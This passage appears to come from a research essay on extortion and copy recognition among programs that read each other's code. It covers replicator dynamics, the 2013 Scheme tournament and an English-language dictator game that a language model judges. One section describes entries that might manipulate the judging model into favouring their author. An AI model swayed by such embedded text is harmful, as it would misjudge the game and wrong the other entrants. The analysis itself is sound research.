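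The winners of Knight and colleagues' tournament suggest a program that could enter a population more easily. It would run the opponent several times against the simulating extortioner, extort any opponent that cooperated every time, and otherwise play as FairBot does. It would get 2.4 from unconditional cooperators. FairBots and its own copies rarely cooperate with extortioners, so it would almost never extort them and would get close to 2 from them. Even a small share of unconditional cooperators would give it an advantage over FairBot. But as it spread, it would drive out those cooperators, and the remaining programs would all cooperate with each other, leaving it no program to extort.

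### What copy recognition adds

Copy-recognising extortioners earn 2 from each other. They return only 60% of the cooperation they receive from any program whose text differs at all from their own, so no such program can earn more than 0.8 from them. A single newcomer therefore always does worse than they do.

They can also spread more easily than plain extortioners. When a few of them are among defectors or simulating extortioners, they gain an advantage as soon as they begin to meet each other. They do better than unconditional cooperators at any share of the population, because they earn 2.4 from each cooperator and 2 from each copy of themselves. They therefore replace the cooperators instead of coexisting with them.

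FairBot is harder to displace. If the population contains only FairBots and copy-recognising extortioners, each program earns 2 from its own kind and almost nothing from the other, so whichever makes up more than about half of the population takes over. Unconditional cooperators help the extortioners. If the rest of the population is half FairBots and half cooperators, copy-recognising extortioners earn more than the average of the others once they make up more than about one third of the population.

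This success comes mostly from recognising copies rather than from extortion. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its copies, does at least as well against most programs in the table. For example, it gets 3 against an unconditional cooperator, while the copy-recognising extortioner gets 2.4. Extortion helps only against opponents that reward it, such as the variant of DupocBot that cooperates with anyone it can prove will cooperate at least 60% of the time. Against this variant, the extortioner gets 2.4 and CliqueBot gets 0. A copy-recognising extortioner can therefore invade a population of such programs, where the others get 2, but CliqueBot cannot.

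Programs like this also help plain extortioners last, because they yield to extortion as unconditional cooperators do but defect against defectors. A population with one simulating extortioner for every two of these programs earns 1.6 on average, while a constant defector entering it earns 0 and a FairBot about 1.3. Even so, copy-recognising extortioners can displace the plain ones, and unconditional cooperators can slowly replace the yielding programs, because those two types earn the same. If cooperators exceed about 53% of the population, defectors can invade again.

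### Does exact comparison make the advantage last?

Comparing whole programs removes the main weakness of tags, which is that a cheat can carry a tag without behaving like the others that carry it. A program that passes an exact comparison has the same code as the program that checks it, so it will also cooperate with its copies.

This works only if the opponent reads the same code that runs, and that code alone determines the program's behaviour. Two identical programs may act differently if they read a setting from outside their code, such as the player's number in Tennenholtz's construction. A cheat could exploit such a setting, so an extortioner who wants to trust her copies should write a program that doesn't depend on one.

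Rival programs can also use exact comparison to recognise their own copies. CliqueBots and copy-recognising extortioners defect against each other, so the more common program wins. A rival program can therefore displace established copy-recognising extortioners only after it makes up more than half of the population. Adami and Hintze's arms race depends on small changes that immediately raise a program's payoff, and no small change does so in this population.

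This protection also makes the program as fragile as CliqueBot. If a programmer adds even a comment to her copy, it and the other copies extort each other, so it earns 0 while they earn 2. If two groups word the same program differently, the smaller group dies out.

Programs that base their choices on an opponent's behaviour still cooperate with each other when their code differs. Suppose 80% of a population consists of eight versions of the copy-recognising extortioner, each with a 10% share, and the other 20% are FairBots. Each extortioner recognises only a tenth of the population and averages about 0.21. The FairBots average about 0.42, even if they are all written differently, so they spread.

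The extortioners could use a looser test that ignores comments, spacing and the names of variables. Since these don't affect what a program does, extortioners that differ only in these ways would cooperate again, and the test still wouldn't accept mimics. Loosening the test further is harder, because the looser it is, the more the programs that pass can differ in behaviour. If a program only has to look like an extortioner to pass, mimics can pass too, as they can with a tag.

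### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied how programs spread in the same donation game. Their library contained eight deterministic programs, which always make the same move against the same opponent. Four were the constant cooperator, the constant defector, DupocBot and its more trusting counterpart CupodBot. The other four chose their moves by simulating the opponent, mostly against the constant programs. One of these, TitForTatBot, cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the constant cooperator.

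They worked out how each pair of programs would play, then found all the equilibria in which each player picks a program at random with fixed probabilities. There are infinitely many, but all are mixtures of 21 *extreme* equilibria, which fall into three connected groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
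| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator equations to 1,000 random starting populations to see which group each would reach. All of them reached full cooperation, and DupocBot made up at least 15% of every final population. In 955 of them, it coexisted with the constant cooperator and TitForTatBot. At equilibrium, full cooperation requires a DupocBot share of at least one ninth, because otherwise some other program could profit by exploiting the cooperators.

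Changing the library had little effect on the result. With two "troll" programs added, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. With two further proof-based programs, the figure returned to 100%. The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Assuming the other answer to that question lowered the figure for the original library to 95.9%.

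Duclaux and colleagues also limited the information programs had about each other. Each program received only probabilities for which program it was facing, and cooperated if the chance of a suitable partner was high enough. Programs that required a chance of at least 50% reached full cooperation with little information, while those that required certainty reached it only when they could identify the opponent exactly. A copy-recognising extortioner also requires certainty, so it would probably lose its advantage quickly if it could see only part of its opponent's code.

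The library contains no extortioner, and a deterministic program cannot return 60% of an opponent's cooperation. The library also has no program that recognises copies of itself. The study shows that cooperation can spread among programs that read each other, but with this library it doesn't test whether extortion could stop that spread.

We can partly fill this gap by adding a simulating extortioner to the final populations. It earns 2.4 from the constant cooperator and 0 from DupocBot. If TitForTatBot simulates a randomised opponent once, it would cooperate with the extortioner 60% of the time and give it 1.44. Among the fully cooperative equilibria, the extortioner does best in the one with two thirds constant cooperators, two ninths TitForTatBots and one ninth DupocBots. It earns 1.92 there while everyone else earns 2, so it can't invade this or any other fully cooperative equilibrium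 in the library.

The copy-recognising extortioner comes closer. When rare, it also earns 1.92 from that population, but it gets 2 from every copy it meets. We calculate that it has to make up only about 6% of the population to earn more than the average of the others. Against DupocBots alone, it would have to make up half. Nobody has simulated how often populations that start with both kinds of program would end up with the extortioners.

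## Tournaments in which entrants could read each other's strategies

Several public tournaments have let people submit strategies that could read each other. Any entrant could have tried extortion, but none of the entries described in the tournaments' results or discussions was an extortioner. Many entries did defect against unconditional cooperators, or defect to punish defectors.

### The 2013 tournament of Scheme programs

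In 2013, Alex Mennen invited readers of the website LessWrong to write programs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in Scheme, a programming language in which a program can easily run another's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that cooperated if its opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. Programs could also use random numbers, so the rules allowed the simulating extortioner.

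There were 21 entries, and each pair met once. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, Margaret Sy's program, defected 80% of the time, and the next two defected half the time.

Luck had a large effect on this ranking. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times and got a different order.

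| Entry | How it played | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Flipped a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Flipped a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three unconditional cooperators | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |
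| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched for words in the opponent's code | 20 | 24.2 |

Defection did well because few programs punished it. One participant checked every program that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector. The entrant selbram had expected much more mutual cooperation, and had written the program to copy opponents that passed a test of how they handled their own source code.

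Extortion would have earned less than defection from many of these opponents, because returning some of an opponent's cooperation is worthwhile only if the opponent would otherwise withdraw it. One entrant counted four programs that moved at random. Together with the three unconditional cooperators, they made up a third of the field, and none of them responded to their opponents. In the donation game, the simulating extortioner earns 2.4 from an unconditional cooperator and 1.2 from a coin flipper, while a constant defector earns 3 and 1.5.

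### Matching words instead of behaviour

The program that came last in both the original tournament and the reruns decided whether to cooperate by checking for certain words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", the name for a program that prints its own text. It would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, because that program's code did not contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

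Another entrant tried to make a program recognise its own copies, and later invited future contestants to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source code. This token is as easy to imitate as the visible tags in Adami and Hintze's simulations.

Running an opponent's code was more informative than searching it for words, but a program that did so could crash or run out of time. One entrant's variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Opponents that timed out got 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection, while Quinn still got 1.

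Quinn gained no points from the delay, but it lowered a rival's score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* points out that prizes based on rank reward this kind of behaviour. It proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, so that each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. Ranking would also distort a test of extortion. A victim who complies in the donation game gains 0.8 but gives the extortioner 2.4, so the victim may prefer to refuse if both are competing for the same prize.

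In a later contest on the prediction market site Manifold, *Which 240 character program wins*, entrants submitted a line of JavaScript that set a variable to 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. Each program received its opponent's source as a string, along with both programs' ID numbers. The numbers followed the order of submission, so a program could recognize a known rival without reading its code.

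One entry counted the ones and zeros in its opponent's source and then drew a random number. An opponent could change those counts by adding a comment, without changing its move. The 240-character limit made simulation difficult, because a simulating extortioner would have had to turn the opponent's string into a working function and supply its own source as the input.

### Strategies in plain language

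In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, announced on LessWrong in November 2025, strategies are written in a few paragraphs of English instead of source code. In each encounter, one strategy, the dictator, divides an endowment between itself and a recipient. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both texts and works out what division the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays every other as both dictator and recipient.

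A reader suggested using programs instead, but the organiser thought this had proved unworkable because a program complex enough to analyse other programs is too complex for them to analyse.

The utilities are logarithmic, so an extra unit matters more to a player who has received little. Without this, sharing would create no joint gain. If the endowment is 60 units, two players who share equally each get 30 in both of their encounters, and two players who take everything each get 60 in one encounter and nothing in the other, so each ends up with 60 units either way. With logarithmic utilities, both prefer mutual sharing, but each still does better as dictator by taking everything, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

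The example tournament had six strategies. *Tiger* always took everything and *friend-to-all* always shared equally. The other four set conditions on the recipient's strategy:

- *Anti-exploiter* shared with any strategy that aimed for some kind of cooperation.
- *Conditional-cooperator* shared with strategies that shared with each other but not with those that wouldn't reciprocate.
- *Intelligence* shared with strategies whose choices depended on the recipient's text in a way that would be hard to program without AI.
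- *Hard-line* refused to share with selfish strategies, or with strategies that were generous to selfish ones.

The table shows how many of the 60 units each dictator gave to three of the recipients.

| Dictator | To tiger | To friend-to-all | To conditional-cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Friend-to-all** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Conditional-cooperator** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
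| **Intelligence** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Hard-line** | 0 | 0 | 30 |

All four conditional strategies punished tiger, and three of them also took everything from friend-to-all. In *Round 6*, hard-line kept all 60 units because friend-to-all was "overly generous". In *Round 18*, conditional-cooperator did the same because friend-to-all shared with everyone. Friend-to-all lost 30 units each time, which could be described as cheating or as punishment for subsidising selfish players.

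None of the six strategies demanded an unequal split. Hard-line resembles an extortioner in that its generosity depends on the other player's strategy, but it gives half to players that share only with other cooperators.

Setting conditions helped only because utilities were logarithmic. Leaving out encounters between copies of the same strategy, we calculate that tiger and conditional-cooperator each collected 330 units and friend-to-all 180. But tiger received nothing in four of its ten encounters, while conditional-cooperator received nothing in only one. Conditional-cooperator therefore has the higher total utility as long as receiving nothing counts as worse than receiving 15 units.

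### How an extortioner would have fared in the dictator game

Suppose a strategy gave 20 units to anyone who gave it 30, and nothing to anyone else. A victim who complied would get 30 units as dictator and 20 as recipient, while one who refused would get 60 and nothing. A victim who cared only about the total would refuse, since 50 is less than 60. With logarithmic utilities, the game needs some minimum utility, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If receiving nothing counts as receiving one unit, the victim does better by complying, because adding logarithms ranks outcomes by their product, and 30 × 20 is more than 60 × 1. He would comply even if the extortioner returned only three units. Logarithmic utilities reward fairness, but they also give a victim more reason to avoid getting nothing.

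Some entries might have been easy to extort. In *Round 17*, Intelligence shared equally with hard-line after the model classified hard-line's conditions as too complex for a simple script. Intelligence would presumably have shared with an extortioner whose conditions were equally complex, since its rule does not depend on what Intelligence would get in return.

In a later tournament, dictators could only share equally or take everything. One strategy, *chivalry*, treated its opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. In *Round 32*, it took everything from hard-line, because hard-line would have taken everything from an unconditional sharer. It also took everything from conditional-cooperator, intelligence and tiger, but shared with friend-to-all, anti-exploiter and a copy of itself.

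Chivalry punished strategies that cheat naive cooperators, but those strategies retaliated. In *Round 20*, hard-line predicted that chivalry would take from it, so it classed chivalry as selfish and took everything in return. Each therefore got 60 units in one encounter and nothing in the other.

The same rule offers some protection against extortion in the donation game. TitForTatBot, from the library that Duclaux and colleagues studied, follows this rule and holds the simulating extortioner to a payoff of 1.44. TitForTatBot earns only 0.48, less than the 0.8 it would get by complying, but the entrant who submitted the extortioner would have done better with a fair program. She could get around the rule by submitting a program that cooperates fully with unconditional cooperators and extorts everyone else.

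### Can a text manipulate the model that reads it?

The first person to reply to the dictator game's announcement predicted that it would become a contest in adversarial prompt-writing, in which the most successful entry would be a text that made the model favour its author whatever the other strategy specified. The organiser answered that people reviewed the strategies by hand and rejected clear attempts at this.

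Friend-to-all's text happened to include a line saying that the output was always 30 units each, which the model could have mistaken for an instruction. When friend-to-all was the recipient, the model had to treat this line only as information about the other player. It did so in *Round 31* when friend-to-all faced hard-line, conditional-cooperator and intelligence, each of which kept all 60 units. These three cases don't show how the model would handle a text written to deceive it. An extortioner could gain more from such a text than from a credible threat, for instance by persuading the model that refusing her was against the victim's own rules.

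### Language models as players and programmers

Language models can also write the programs, which removes one obstacle seen in the 2013 tournament. One entrant submitted a program that always cooperated, partly because he didn't know Scheme well enough to write the more complex programs he had tried in Python.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how well leading language models could predict and classify the strategies of programs. It also had models play repeated games by submitting programs and adapting them as they went, both in pairs and in evolving populations. The resulting programs included cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive ones. These labels don't separate extortion from other behaviour. A program that maximises its payoff might defect against an unconditional cooperator, cooperate fully with a FairBot and extort an opponent that accepts 60%. To identify extortion,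 we need to know how much cooperation the program returned and whether its opponent gained by cooperating.

Two other studies had language models play repeated games without reading their opponents' strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classical strategies, with 20 runs for each pairing. The models, which saw the history of moves, won more often and by larger margins as matches grew longer. These wins don't show that the models scored highly, because a player can beat its opponents without earning a high score, as the extortioners did in Knight and colleagues' tournament.

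*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had models play against each other and against fixed strategies, and told them in advance that a game would last ten rounds. The fixed strategies were deterministic, so they could not have included Press and Dyson's extortioners. Those have to randomise after mutual cooperation, because always cooperating there would be fair and always defecting would break the ratio they enforce. Ten rounds would also be too few to enforce that ratio precisely. Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament of repeated games did include an extortioner, called Extort-2 in the Axelrod library's *Overview of strategies*, but its opponents could not read its code.

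### A direct test of extortion

No published study appears to have tested extortion between programs that can read each other's full code. The closest is the version of D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo's trust game in which participants submitted programs. A direct test would need to show whether people or language models comply with an extortionate program they can read, and whether anyone profits from submitting one.

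In the first part of such an experiment, each participant would read one randomly assigned program and write a reply to it for the donation game. The program would be a FairBot, a simulating extortioner, a program that strictly demands full cooperation, or a constant defector. A participant who cares only about the payoff should cooperate fully with the first three and defect against the fourth.

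A low rate of cooperation with the extortioner could mean that participants objected to the unequal split or that they misunderstood the code. Asking them to predict their payoffs would help distinguish the two. A control group would also help if complying still earned the participant 0.8 but the program's owner received 0.8 too. Participants who refused because of the inequality should then comply. A third group could receive a machine-checked statement of how much cooperation the program returns, as a commenter on the 2013 results suggested for future tournaments.

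In the second part, both sides would write programs without seeing each other's, using the two-group design to remove the incentive for spite. The organisers would then run every program against four test programs to find out what it does. Ignoring the small effects of ε, the chances of cooperation should be these:

| Type of program | Against a constant cooperator | Against a coin flipper | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot |
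|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes defection (FairBot) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats naive cooperators (PrudentBot) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulating extortioner | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict demand for full cooperation | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chance would have to affect the results much less than it did in the 2013 tournament. Someone who always cooperates with the extortioner gets 2 or −1 in each encounter, so estimating their average payoff with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 216 runs. The organisers should therefore give participants their average payoff over many runs.

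Extortion with a factor of 3 would be advantageous if opponents' average cooperation with the extortioner exceeded the five-sixths limit that graded refusers use. Publishing the programs from the second part and then repeating it with new ones would show whether victims begin to refuse once their refusals can influence what others submit.
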